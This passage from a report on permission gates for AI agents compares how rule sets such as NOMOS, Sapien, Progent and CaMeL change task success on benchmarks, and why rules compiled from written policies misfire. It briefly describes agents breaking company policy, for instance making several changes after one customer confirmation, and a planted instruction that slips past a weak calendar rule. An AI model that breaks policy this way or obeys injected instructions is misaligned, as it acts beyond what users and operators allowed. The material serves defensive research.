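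### Rule sets that stayed manageable

One of the universities in the Bauer and colleagues study had about 12,000 people on campus and a high turnover. The manager of its swipe-card system linked it to the registrar's records to avoid adding and removing people one by one. New arrivals automatically gained access to shared facilities, and leavers automatically lost it. Department administrators could then concentrate on their own rooms. The manager also made sure that each door had only one group that could change its rules, and refused a request for two departments to share a door.

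At a non-profit organisation with about 200 people, two administrators resisted exceptions and rarely granted them, so only a few were ever in force. Once or twice a year they reviewed the list of people who could open each door, and occasionally found someone who shouldn't have been on it.

A short list of rules can be misleading, however. Another administrator refused to put any exceptions into his system. Its rules stayed simple because security guards handled the exceptions, keeping a separate list of people they could let into particular rooms.

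Another option is to split a large rule set. Wool recommends giving a new part of the network its own firewall instead of adding more rules to the main one. A mistake in either firewall then exposes a smaller part of the network. By his formula, the total number of mistakes wouldn't fall, since one firewall with a complexity of 1,000 should have about 14 kinds of mistake, while two with a complexity of 500 should have nearly 12 each. An owner with several agents could likewise give each its own short set of rules, so that a careless exception for one wouldn't loosen the limits on the others.

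Making rules easier to change may reduce both kinds of error. *A user study of policy creation in a flexible access-control system* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2008) compared the access that people wanted to grant in an office building with the access they granted. Physical keys made changes slow and awkward. When people used a system that let them change permissions quickly, their rules were closer to what they wanted and less permissive. People have less reason to hand out a key in advance if a colleague can get access within minutes of needing it.

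## How much useful work do gates cost AI agents?

When researchers add a gate, the change in an agent's success rate on a whole set of tasks ranges from a loss of 76 percentage points to a gain of 24, depending mostly on what the rules require and what the tasks involve. When a rule fits a task badly, a person can phone an administrator or borrow a colleague's access, but an agent behind a gate can do little except try another permitted action, so it should finish fewer tasks.

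### The tasks

Most of the measurements come from three benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks, with 16 in banking, 21 in the team-chat program Slack, 20 in travel and 40 in an office workspace. τ²-bench (tau-squared-bench) simulates customer service under a written policy, then checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks, which take dozens of turns and draw on 32 applications with more than 600 tools in total.

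### Where the rules come from

Four of the systems that researchers have tested get their rules from different places.

In CaMeL, a 2025 research system, a model turns the user's request into a short program before reading any outside material. CaMeL then tracks where each piece of data came from and checks tool calls against policies that engineers wrote in advance.

Progent's rules restrict which tools an agent can call and with what arguments. A person can write the rules, but in the automatic version a model writes them for each request and updates them while the agent works.

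Yu and colleagues built NOMOS, a gate that compiles a policy document into rules once and applies those rules to every task. AgentDojo has no policy document, so they wrote a one-page policy for each of its four suites.

In Sapien, a model writes a new policy for each request, using only the request and the tool documentation. The policy's rules can refer to the results of earlier tool calls.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to refund the person who sent them money last week. The NOMOS banking rules allow payments to anyone the user has named or who appears in the account's history, so they allow this refund. Sapien could restrict the payment to a sender and an amount found in last week's transactions. Progent can't specify the payee at first, because the request doesn't name one. According to *Sapien*, Progent handles such cases by passing each tool's output back to a model, which rewrites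 the rules.

If a model writes a bad rule for one request, that task may fail, but the next request gets a new set of rules. A bad rule compiled from a document, however, applies to every task until someone corrects it.

### Losses on ordinary tasks

Yu and colleagues report a 77% success rate for CaMeL in its headline setting, against 84% for an agent without it, a loss of about seven of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Across six model configurations, the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points. CaMeL's design was the same each time, so much of the loss probably depends on how well the model can work within it, for instance by planning a task before seeing the data.

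Progent's own report, as Yu and colleagues cite it, gives a success rate of 79.4% without the gate and 76.3% with automatically written rules, a loss of 3 points. When Yu and colleagues reran the automatic version on AgentDojo's banking tasks, the loss was 16.7 points (95% interval 4.2 to 31.2). The agent attempted each of the 16 tasks three times with Progent and three times without it, and succeeded in 30 of 48 runs with it and 38 of 48 without.

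The rerun covered only one of AgentDojo's four suites, and the same small open model, Gemma 4 26B, both acted as the agent and wrote the rules. A weaker model probably writes rules that fit the task less well. AgentDojo's own tool filter, which limits an agent to a set of tools for each task, lowered Gemma's score by 20.8 points on the same banking tasks. *Sapien* reports that, with four stronger models, a similar list of permitted tools reduced the number of tasks completed by at most two of AgentDojo's 97. Yu and colleagues also work for the company that owns NOMOS, a rival to Progent, although they report NOMOS's own losses in detail.

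With Sapien, two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.8 Flash) each completed between one and five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than they did without a gate. For a single model, even a loss of five is hard to distinguish from chance. If five tasks changed from success to failure and none changed the other way, a split at least that lopsided would still happen by chance 1 time in 16. But all four models completed fewer tasks, so Sapien probably slightly reduces how many tasks agents complete.

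*Sapien* reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash with a gate came within 4% of its success rate without one across the full set of 108 Toolathlon tasks. The other three models attempted only 20 randomly chosen tasks because of the expense. On those 20 tasks, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with the gate and 45 without it. With the gate, Claude Opus 5 completed two fewer tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed one fewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same number. Claude Sonnet 5 completed one more task with the gate, having run out of turns on it without the gate.

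The researchers denied every agent, including the ungated one, a tool that runs arbitrary Python code. The ban affected a handful of tasks, and the difference between 43 and 45 doesn't include any work lost as a result.

Sapien often blocked legitimate work because its model had guessed wrongly about data it hadn't been given. One rule required a booking at the "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Other policies left out a tool that the agent needed for reading.

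More detailed rules don't necessarily reduce the amount of useful work an agent does. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, a simple list of permitted tools did worse than Sapien with three of the four models. Such a list has to permit or withhold a tool like email for the whole task, and the model writing the list often withheld sensitive tools that the request hadn't explicitly called for. Sapien could allow such a tool for a narrow purpose.

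NOMOS had the widest range of results. With Gemma as the agent, the number of successful travel tasks fell from 15 to 14 out of 20, and successful banking runs fell from 38 to 34 out of 48. Either difference could be due to chance. Completed tasks fell from 35 to 26 out of 40 in the office workspace and from 19 to 3 out of 21 in Slack, and both of these losses are too large to be due to chance.

The 8.3 points lost on banking include ordinary variation between runs, because some of the extra failures came in runs where the gate refused nothing. The gate refused only three calls in the 48 banking runs, and one of those was a refund that the agent had mistakenly addressed to the user's own account. But the policy might reduce success more on banking tasks that Yu and colleagues hadn't seen, because they had already revised it after seeing its effect on harmless tasks. The first version required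 the user to confirm a payment in a separate message, which is impossible in AgentDojo because the user gives a single instruction and never replies.

An average over all of AgentDojo hides these differences. Weighted by the number of tasks in each suite, average success fell from 84% to 56% with NOMOS. The Slack suite has about a fifth of the tasks but accounts for nearly 60% of the loss. Without Slack, success would have fallen from 82% to 68%.

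### When the user has not named the target

Under most of the Slack rules, the gate refuses a call if its target, such as a channel, a person or a web address, doesn't appear in anything the user wrote.

Suppose a user writes, "Summarise the article Bob posted and send it to the team." The agent finds a link in Bob's message and tries to open it. The gate blocks the request because the user never typed that address, so the agent can't read the article or summarise it.

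The rule exists because a hidden instruction could also supply a link or a recipient. The rule can't distinguish that link from Bob's, because both came from something the agent read. Yu and colleagues conclude that tuning cannot remove the loss while the rule accepts only targets the user named. A different set of Slack rules kept success at 57%, but only because some of them never took effect, a common defect in compiled rules.

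The gate allowed actions on named targets. In the harmless runs from Slack, travel and the office workspace, it let through 29 calls that changed something. Most of the loss came from tasks where the agent had to find the target itself.

Banking lost less because its rule accepts a second source, the account's transaction history. Most banking tasks involve paying someone the user has named or paid before. Suppose the payment assistant's owner says, "Pay the electrician's invoice." If the account number appears only on the invoice, the gate refuses the first payment. Once the owner has paid the electrician another way, the account number is in the history and the gate allows the next payment.

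A Slack gate could use a similar source, such as the workspace's list of channels and members. That might let the agent complete tasks that send a message to an existing channel, though it wouldn't help with a new link from Bob. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether a gate could accept such records without losing protection.

### What this predicts for open-ended work

If this explanation is right, the same kind of rule will prevent a lot of useful work on open-ended tasks. People often delegate a task because they don't know the details. Someone who asks an agent to clear an inbox or chase late suppliers hasn't named the recipients, and may not know who they are.

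Longer tasks make this worse, because refusals add up over a task just as small false-block rates do. Suppose the user hasn't named the target of 10% of an agent's changes, independently for each change. The gate would refuse at least one change in 10% of tasks with one change, 41% of tasks with five and 88% of tasks with 20. Real tasks will differ, since a user may name every target in one request and none in another. Yu and colleagues haven't tested their explanation on tasks outside the four suites they used to develop it.

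Sapien's results suggest that other kinds of rule can avoid much of the loss. Its AgentDojo tests included the Slack tasks, yet no model lost more than five tasks across all four suites. Sapien can let an agent act on targets it finds in a place the user pointed to. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, for instance, Sapien writes the rest of the policy only after the agent has fetched the list. The models tested with Sapien were also much stronger than Gemma, so the comparison with NOMOS doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

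This approach depends on the user making a specific request. *Sapien* acknowledges that a vague request leads to a wide policy, which might permit harmful calls. If a user says only "deal with anything urgent", a gate has to refuse many reasonable actions or allow many that the user might not want. A test of benign utility detects the work lost when a policy is too narrow, but it doesn't measure how much protection is lost when the policy is too wide.

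### When a gate raises success

A gate can also save a task by stopping a mistake that the agent couldn't undo. In τ²-bench, for example, the airline's cancellation tool carries out any properly formed request, even one that the policy forbids. If a customer asks for a forbidden cancellation and the agent makes it, the database is wrong and the task fails. When a gate blocks the cancellation, the agent can still explain the policy to the customer and leave the booking alone, which is the correct result.

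Yu and colleagues tested Gemma with and without NOMOS on 50 airline tasks, with five runs of each. Its success rate was 39.2% without NOMOS and 47.6% with it, but the 95% interval for the gain was −1.2 to +18.0 points, so the gain could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that Gemma succeeded more consistently with NOMOS. Its estimated chance of succeeding in all of three runs of the same task rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, with an interval for the gain of 2.6 to 25.4 points.

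A second model, Llama-3.3-70B, gained more from the same rules. Its success rate rose by 24 points, from 22.8% to 46.8% (interval 13.2 to 35.6 points). It had broken the policy more often than Gemma, so the gate had more violations to block.

These gains don't mean that the agents made more changes for customers. With the gate, Llama succeeded in 117 of 250 runs but made only 28 database changes in total, so in at least 89 of the successful runs it correctly changed nothing. An airline would value those runs, since a wrongly cancelled booking is expensive. But a gate will do better on a benchmark with many requests that an agent should decline, and worse on one with many unnamed targets.

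Gates written by hand can have the same effect. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) put four gates around GPT-4o mini, an older small model, on the airline tasks. The gates blocked ineligible cancellations, incorrect baggage updates, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hadn't read. The agent succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) without the gates and 105 of 250 (42.0%) with them. In a second experiment with 750 new runs in each condition, the success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

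Most of the gain came from tasks in which a gate refused something. On those 26 tasks, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. Weighting the two changes by the number of tasks gives

(26/50 × 19.2) + (24/50 × 5.0) = 12.4 points,

with 10.0 of them from tasks in which a gate acted.

The four gates varied widely in accuracy. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it refused a call, and it produced most of the gain. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. Overall task success still improved, so someone who looked only at that measure could easily leave the inaccurate gate in place.

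*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes FORGE, which checks each action against rules about the events that led to it. Yu and colleagues report that, on six selected airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, FORGE raised success from 52 of 90 runs (58%) to 88 of 90 (98%). Results on six selected tasks are weak evidence of the effect on the whole benchmark.

### Why the same gate can help or hurt

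A gate has to prevent more failures than it causes if it is to raise success. Let *v* be the share of runs in which the agent would otherwise ruin the task with a forbidden action, and *r* the share of those runs that it completes after a refusal. Let *w* be the share of runs that would have succeeded without the gate but fail because of a false block. The change in success is then

*vr* − *w*.

Suppose a gate ruins 3% of runs through false blocks. If the agent would have ruined 30% of runs without the gate, and with it recovers in half of those, the success rate rises by 15 − 3 = 12 percentage points. If a better agent would have ruined only 4% and also recovers in half of those, the same rules change the success rate by 2 − 3 = −1 point.

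*v* can be large only if the agent attempts forbidden actions and the tools would otherwise carry them out. The gate must also be able to detect these actions from the call and the recorded facts, and the agent must have an acceptable way to finish after a refusal.

Retail tasks in τ²-bench don't meet one of these conditions, because many retail tools already check the relevant facts, such as whether an order is still pending, and return an error if the change isn't allowed. The agent can recover from that error without a gate. Reddy and colleagues found that gates added little on these tasks. On the 114 retail tasks, Yu and colleagues measured a change from 52.4% to 50.2%, with an interval of −7.9 to +3.5 points.

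Raw success rates can also include runs that broke policy. In Yu and colleagues' retail runs, 52 of the 239 ungated successes involved a policy violation, compared with 11 of the 229 gated ones. If only successes without a violation count, the gate raised the success rate from 41.0% to 47.8%. Most of those violations were second changes that the agent made after a single confirmation from the customer. If one confirmation is allowed to cover several changes, the gain shrinks to 0.7 percentage points and could be due to chance.

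AgentDojo's ordinary tasks contain almost nothing for a gate to prevent, so a gate can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes but can hardly ever increase it. When the banking material contained hidden instructions, however, the agent with NOMOS completed 67.4% of the users' tasks, compared with 64.9% for the ungated agent.

Gates should help better models less, because a model that rarely breaks the policy leaves little to correct. Reddy and colleagues' gates refused at least one call in 83 of 250 runs with GPT-4o mini, but in only 43 of 250 with the newer GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's success rate still rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates, though the interval for that gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and they didn't repeat the experiment. None of the models in these airline tests is among today's strongest.

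### Alarms in harmless runs

Zheng and colleagues write that formal monitors, which check an agent's actions against rules in a logical language, fire on 29.3% of benign runs. This figure is easy to misread as a measure of how much gates reduce useful work. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) obtained it in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* by replaying recorded AgentDojo runs through a monitor. At least one rule fired in 36 of 123 benign runs by GPT-4o (95% interval 22.0% to 37.8%).

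The monitor applied five general rules, which required approval before an agent deleted something, disabled a protection, moved money, sent data outside or changed a device's settings. AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so the monitor treated every payment as unapproved, and the rules amounted to a list of risky types of action.

Kekatos and colleagues didn't rerun the agent, so 29.3% is the share of runs that raised an alarm, not the share of tasks that a gate would have ruined. They consider the rate too high for blocking actions and suggest using the rules to select runs for human review. The rate varied between suites, from 11.1% in travel to 79.2% in banking. With NOMOS, which used a rule that checks whether the payee is known, the loss on the same kind of banking work was only 8.3 points. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that the loss depends on the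 rule as well as the type of work.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) reports benign false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0% on two coding benchmarks, counting only runs in which its gate could trace every action.

### The measurements side by side

The table lists changes in task success and leaves out counts of alarms. The intervals are 95% ranges for the change in percentage points. The figures for CaMeL, FORGE and Progent's own test are as Yu and colleagues report them.

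| System | Tasks | Model | Success without → with gate | Loss or gain | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | Headline setting | 84% → 77% | −7 points | Losses of 3 to 32 points across six model configurations |
| Progent, own test | AgentDojo | Progent's own setup | 79.4% → 76.3% | −3.1 points | No interval quoted |
| Progent, rerun | Banking, 16 tasks | Gemma 4 26B | 79.2% → 62.5% | −16.7 points | −31.2 to −4.2 |
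| NOMOS | Travel, 20 tasks | Gemma 4 26B | 75.0% → 70.0% | −5.0 points | −20.0 to +10.0 |
| NOMOS | Banking, 16 tasks | Gemma 4 26B | 79.2% → 70.8% | −8.3 points | −20.8 to +2.1 |
| NOMOS | Office workspace, 40 tasks | Gemma 4 26B | 87.5% → 65.0% | −22.5 points | −37.5 to −7.5 |
| NOMOS | Slack, 21 tasks | Gemma 4 26B | 90.5% → 14.3% | −76.2 points | −90.5 to −57.1 |
| Sapien | AgentDojo, 97 tasks | Two Gemini and two Claude models | Varies by model | 1 to 5 fewer tasks | Could be chance for any one model |
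| Sapien | Toolathlon, 108 tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Within 4% of the ungated rate | Small | One model only |
| Sapien | Toolathlon, 20 tasks | Same four models, including Claude Opus 5 | 45 → 43 of 80 runs | −2 runs | From 2 fewer to 1 more, by model |
| NOMOS | Airline, 50 tasks | Gemma 4 26B | 39.2% → 47.6% | +8.4 points | −1.2 to +18.0 |
| NOMOS | Airline, 50 tasks | Llama-3.3-70B | 22.8% → 46.8% | +24.0 points | +13.2 to +35.6 |
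| NOMOS | Retail, 114 tasks | Gemma 4 26B | 52.4% → 50.2% | −2.2 points | −7.9 to +3.5 |
| Reddy and colleagues' four gates | Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o mini | 29.6% → 42.0% | +12.4 points | +4.0 to +21.2; similar gain in a second experiment |
| Reddy and colleagues' four gates | Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% → 71.6% | +10.4 points | +0.4 to +20.8; not repeated |
| FORGE | Airline and retail, six selected tasks | — | 58% → 98% | +40 points | Too few tasks to generalise |

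## Why do rules taken from written policies misfire?

Turning a company's written policies into rules by hand takes engineers' time, so researchers have tried having language models do it. But people write policies for staff, who fill in the gaps. An employee told to authenticate customers before doing anything else knows that looking up the customer's account is allowed. A gate can't fill in these gaps, so it can block an allowed action or let a forbidden one through.

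### From a sentence to a rule

The airline policy in τ²-bench includes the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The compiler that Yu and colleagues built turns it into a rule in four stages:

1. The compiler splits the document into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. A language model reads each clause and proposes rules of the form "block when this condition holds". It has to choose the condition from a fixed list and name the tools that the rule covers. Here it chooses "the cabin is basic economy" and the tool that changes a reservation's flights. The model does this five times, because its answers vary.
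3. Ordinary code checks each proposal. The condition and the tool both exist, and the condition needs a reservation number, which the tool takes as an argument, so this proposal passes. The compiler then drops proposals that only a minority of the five runs produced.
4. The compiler saves the remaining rules in a file, each with the sentence behind it. The gate repeats most of the checks when it loads the file.

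For each domain, a person has to prepare the list of conditions, the code that tests them, and two tables. One table lists the arguments each condition reads, and the other lists the tools that can satisfy it. The checks in the third stage use these tables but not the policy text, so they can show that a rule is able to work, but not that it means the same thing as the policy sentence it came from.

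### A rule that blocked its own precondition

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation, using an email address or a name and zip code. From this, the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. The blocked tools included the two lookups that perform authentication, so the agent could never have authenticated a customer or used any tool.

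The compiler can repair this without understanding the sentence. If *T* is the set of tools that a rule blocks and *E* is the set of tools that can satisfy its condition, the compiler replaces *T* with

*T* ∖ *E*.

This removed the two lookups from the rule and left the others blocked until the agent had authenticated the customer. But the check handles one rule at a time, so it misses pairs of rules in which each blocks the tool the other needs. Yu and colleagues wrote such a pair as a test, and the gate loaded it without flagging a problem.

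Structural defects like this one affected 29 of the 79 airline proposals and 7 of the 53 retail ones.

| Defect | Effect if the gate enforced the rule | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | Deadlock | 0 | 4 |
| The rule requires confirmation for read-only tools | The customer has to approve a flight-status check | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | The tool never runs | 8 | 1 |
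| No tool in the domain can satisfy the condition | The covered tools never run | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool, and the compiler can't narrow it | Unrelated actions fail | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 | 7 |

The totals include repeats because the five runs often proposed the same rule. After merging duplicates and dropping minority proposals, the compiler kept 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. None of the defective proposals named a tool that didn't exist, so a quick read might not have exposed the mistakes.

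To find out what the checks prevented, Yu and colleagues collected a new set of proposals and compiled it repeatedly with different checks switched off. With every check on, the compiler produced 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules, all of which could function. With every check off, it produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not function, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could not. Switching off any single check left at most three broken rules, so more than one check must have been able to stop several of the eight broken airline rules.

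A broken rule can also let everything through, so a gate that doesn't reduce task success may simply have rules that never apply. In one set of rules compiled for AgentDojo's office tasks, a rule was supposed to stop emails to unknown recipients. It checked an argument called "recipient", but the email tool's argument is called "recipients", so the rule never refused an email. Five of the six pairings of a rule with a tool in that set had the same fault. The agent completed 87.5% of its ordinary tasks, the same as without a gate, and attacks succeeded about as often. A set compiled with an extra check for this fault stopped the attacks but reduced task success to 65%. The two sets were compiled separately, so the repair may not explain the whole difference.

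### A reversed condition

A telecom company's policy required agents to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". In an early compilation, the model turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the company should send one. The rule passed every structural check because its condition and tool both existed and matched.

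Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. For each rule and tool, they counted how many of the tool's calls in successful runs the rule would have refused. The reversed rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. About half of the successful runs included a payment request, so enforcing the rule could have made many of them fail.

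The same condition also covered the tool that restores a suspended phone line. It would have refused none of that tool's 44 calls in successful runs, and the researchers kept it there as a correct restriction. Deleting the whole rule would have removed that protection too, so the compiler reports faults for each rule-tool pair.

The replay check flags a pairing that would have refused at least 90% of such calls. None of the airline or retail pairings reached that level, though the rule requiring confirmation before a booking came closest and would have refused 5 of 6. That high rate doesn't prove the rule is wrong, because agents without a gate often made several changes after a single "yes" from the customer, which the rule exists to stop. Under the gate, an agent can ask again and carry on.

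Agents don't always ask the customer to confirm again before retrying a failed action. In one gated run, a customer confirmed a booking, but it failed because of a formatting error. The agent retried the booking without asking the customer again, and the gate blocked the retry because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent then told the customer that it couldn't complete the booking and transferred the conversation to a human.

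### A rule that covered too much

The basic-economy rule passed both kinds of check but was still wrong. Another clause of the airline policy lets customers change cabin without changing flights, even from basic economy. The same tool handles both flight and cabin changes, so the gate also blocked upgrades that the policy allowed.

Replay didn't flag the rule because the rule refused only 15 of the 43 calls to that tool in successful runs, or about 35%. A threshold of 30% would have caught it, but would also have flagged the confirmation rule for bookings. In general, it is hard to tell from a rule's refusal rate whether it is wrong about only one kind of request or strict on purpose.

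Yu and colleagues found the error by giving a stronger model the full policy and the conversation behind each refusal, then comparing its objections with the recorded facts. All 15 refused calls would have changed only the cabin, and the gate wrongly blocked at least four of them. The stronger model objected to the other 11 for reasons the gate doesn't test, such as how the agent had presented the price.

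One of the 16 hand-written airline rules that the researchers used for comparison contained the same mistake. When they checked the compiled rules against it, all 228 refusals matched it. The mistake also inflated their estimate of how often the ungated agent broke the policy. The rate falls from 66.3% to 63.5% without the upgrades wrongly counted as violations.

Some mistakes make a rule too weak. A travel policy allowed the assistant to add a calendar event only if the user had asked for that title and those participants, but the compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some kind of change. One user had asked the assistant to send an email, so the rule accepted a calendar event that an attacker had planted. The rule was also too strict in places. It looked for particular verbs and refused a user who asked the assistant to "add an event". When the same model compiled the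 same policy another time, it bound the calendar tool to a stricter condition that would have stopped the attack.

A clause can also produce no rule. The compiler extracted proposals from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve. Structural checks and replay can't find a missing rule, because they start from the rules that exist.

### Guard code and its tests

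A model can also write code instead of choosing conditions from a list. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at IBM that first matches each policy statement to the tools it affects. A model then writes example requests, some that comply with the statement and some that break it. These become tests, and a model writes Python guard code and revises it until the code passes them or the attempts run out.

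Such tests could catch a reversed condition like the telecom one if the examples are right. A test in which the bill is overdue would fail until the code allowed the payment request. But a model also writes the examples, so it could misread a clause and write tests that confirm the misreading.

Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 tests by hand. With the best model, the guards passed an average of 82% when people had matched the policy statements to tools, and 75% when a model had. Guards failed more often on requests they should have allowed, which the researchers attributed to invented code that stopped the guard from finishing. Lengthening the documents with irrelevant policies also made the matching less accurate, lowering its score from 0.80 to as little as 0.65, where 1 is perfect.

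The IBM researchers ran a live test on only the 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Success rose from 45% to 68.5%, but such tasks provide little evidence about false blocks. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) later tested the guards on all 50 airline tasks with newer models. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed in all four attempts.

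| Agent | 24 tasks that call for a refusal, without → with guards | 26 tasks that call for a change, without → with guards | All 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 18 → 21 | 5 → 5 | 46% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 → 24 | 13 → 5 | 72% → 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 → 19 | 6 → 3 | 48% → 44% |

The guards helped all three agents with refusals, but two of the agents lost more on legitimate changes than they gained. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best agent without guards, lost the most. Kang and colleagues have an interest in this result because they propose a rival system. Still, it fits the pattern that guards help an agent less when it already follows the policy.

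The researchers attribute the losses to guards refusing legitimate changes. The guards they ran had access to a tool call's arguments but not the conversation, although the IBM design allows for both. About two-thirds of the airline's requirements concern procedure, such as whether the customer has confirmed a booking, which the booking call's arguments don't record.

### Permission that exists only in the conversation

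Even a rule that correctly reflects the policy can misfire if the facts it needs aren't in a form that code can read. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of failure in a system that checks agents after they act. In this system, a company promises its agent will follow certain rules and sets money aside. If a user reports a violation, a program tests the rule against the agent's logs, and the user gets paid if the agent broke the rule.

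The rules raised false alarms in 22 (7.4%) of the 298 runs that contained no violation. The system didn't block anything, so this rate doesn't measure lost work, but a gate that applied the same rules would probably have refused many of the actions that triggered the alarms.

In 15 of the 22 runs, the user had given permission only in free text. For example, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and included her address. The rule checked recipients against a list drawn from structured records. Her address was only in the message, so the rule treated the email as unauthorised.

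The other seven alarms came from ambiguous policies. One policy required agents to read a file's contents before sharing it outside the company. When a user asked an agent to share a specific file with an outside colleague, the agent did so without opening it. The rule flagged this as a violation, although the user had already chosen the file. Another rule allowed no more than three identical requests, to stop agents getting stuck in loops, but it also flagged an agent that reread a document several times while editing it.

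The seven may not all have been false alarms. Hua and colleagues used three language models to label the runs, and the models judged the rereading acceptable. But two human annotators discussed the same run and decided that it broke the policy. Translating the policy into code more carefully can't settle a disagreement about what the policy requires.

The problem of permission given in free text is sometimes easier to fix. On a set of customer-service tasks, Hua and colleagues added a tool that asks the user to approve an exact action and records the answer as data. They could then write more rules, including one that checks for this approval. The system detected 60% of rule-breaking runs, up from 18%, while false alarms stayed at 1 in 53. However, recording approval this way means asking the user an extra question. The user who supplied his wife's address had already given permission, and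 asking again would interrupt him.

### Rules learned from normal behaviour

Another approach is to derive rules from what an agent normally does, without a policy document. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) recorded 60 ordinary runs each of a research assistant and an IT support agent. Its software learned the order in which the agents used their tools, the patterns in the inputs, and the usual limits on length, processing time and time of day. The gate then refused anything outside those patterns.

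In tests on 80 new legitimate requests, the gate wrongly rejected eight, or 10%. With so few requests, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 19%. Four of the eight had inputs up to five times longer than expected or processing times up to ten times the expected value. The other four followed a sequence of steps that hadn't appeared in the recordings. The gate also let through 2 of 20 requests it should have stopped.

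These rules treat accidents of the recordings as policy. One of them lets the research assistant read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, the earliest and latest times in its data. It would stop the assistant from reading files for a user who starts work at 07:30, although nobody had decided that work should start at 07:33.

Learned rules can also be looser than they appear. Abaev and colleagues describe the same rule as restricting the assistant to text files in two folders. But the last alternative in the pattern they print matches any path without spaces, so the rule also accepts text files from other folders.

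More recordings would help with unfamiliar workflows, but they can also make input patterns too restrictive. A pattern learned from 10 runs accepted any text, while one learned from 60 runs was much narrower. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that no set of recordings can cover every legitimate request, and that making the patterns more general would weaken the protection.

### Would a better model write better rules?

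Yu and colleagues used a small open model, far from the best available, to write most of their rules, so a stronger one might avoid these mistakes. There is good evidence that stronger models help. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models translated existing access policies into words and then back into code. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, reproduced the original meaning 93.7% of the time, compared with 45.8% for other models.

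Yu and colleagues also had a frontier model compile the airline policy, for $1.02. They report only two of the five kinds of structural defect in its work. Six of its 91 proposals referred to an argument that the tool didn't have. The other, more serious defect was a rule that required authentication before the agent could use any of the airline's 14 tools, even though none of those tools performs authentication. The gate's loading check removed the rule, which would otherwise have refused every call.

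With the frontier model's remaining rules, the agent completed 46.4% of airline tasks, compared with 47.6% for the small model's rules and 42.8% for the hand-written ones. The difference between the two compiled sets could easily be due to chance, and with only 50 tasks, the test could have missed a moderate advantage for either. The test also doesn't measure how accurately either set reflects the policy, because most mistakes in a rule affect the completion rate only if a task involves them.

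*AutoCedar* tests a different remedy, settling the meaning before writing the policy. A human or model reviewer approves a short condition for each requirement. The software combines these conditions into a target, and a model writes and corrects the policy until a verifier confirms that it meets the target. The resulting policies matched independently written ones in 178 of 200 cases (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model wrote the policy directly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, likewise found that models usually get a formal language's syntax right but often get the meaning wrong. None of the studies got the rate of meaning errors below 10% on open-ended tasks.

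The verifier can't correct a mistake in the target itself. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who wants her bandmates to be able to download her new album. If the software records "band member" as a role that a user either has or lacks, members of every other band can download it too. Because the policy will match the target, no later check will find the error. The reviewer has to notice that the software doesn't record which band each person belongs to.

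## What can a deterministic gate enforce, and can its rules still be checked?

The musician's policy failed because the software could record that someone was a band member, but not which band they belonged to. A rule can use only the distinctions its language can express. A richer language lets an author fit the rules more closely to what the owner wants, which should reduce false blocks. But richer rules are harder to check before anyone relies on them, and a gate can't enforce some policies in any language.

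### One refund, four kinds of rule

*Sapien* compares rule languages using the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". Suppose that person is Maya, who paid the user $80.

For this request, a tool allowlist has to permit one tool that lists transactions and another that sends money. It can't limit how the agent uses them. Limits on arguments can restrict the payee and the amount, but the author has to set them before the agent has read the transactions, when the gate has no record of Maya. A rule with memory can fill in those details later. In Sapien's notation, such a rule could look like this:

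`list_transactions@past . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(was_sender), amount=PREDICATE(was_amount))`

The dot means "and then", and `@past` stores the transactions so that the two conditions can refer to them. The gate blocks all payments until the agent has listed the transactions. It then allows one payment, to someone who sent money last week and for an amount in last week's records. Conditions written as general code can also do arithmetic on those records.

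| Kind of rule | What it can wrongly allow | What it can wrongly refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | Any amount to any account | The whole refund, if the author considers the payment tool too risky to permit |
| Limits on arguments, such as $100 per payment | $100 to a thief | The refund, if Maya had paid $120 |
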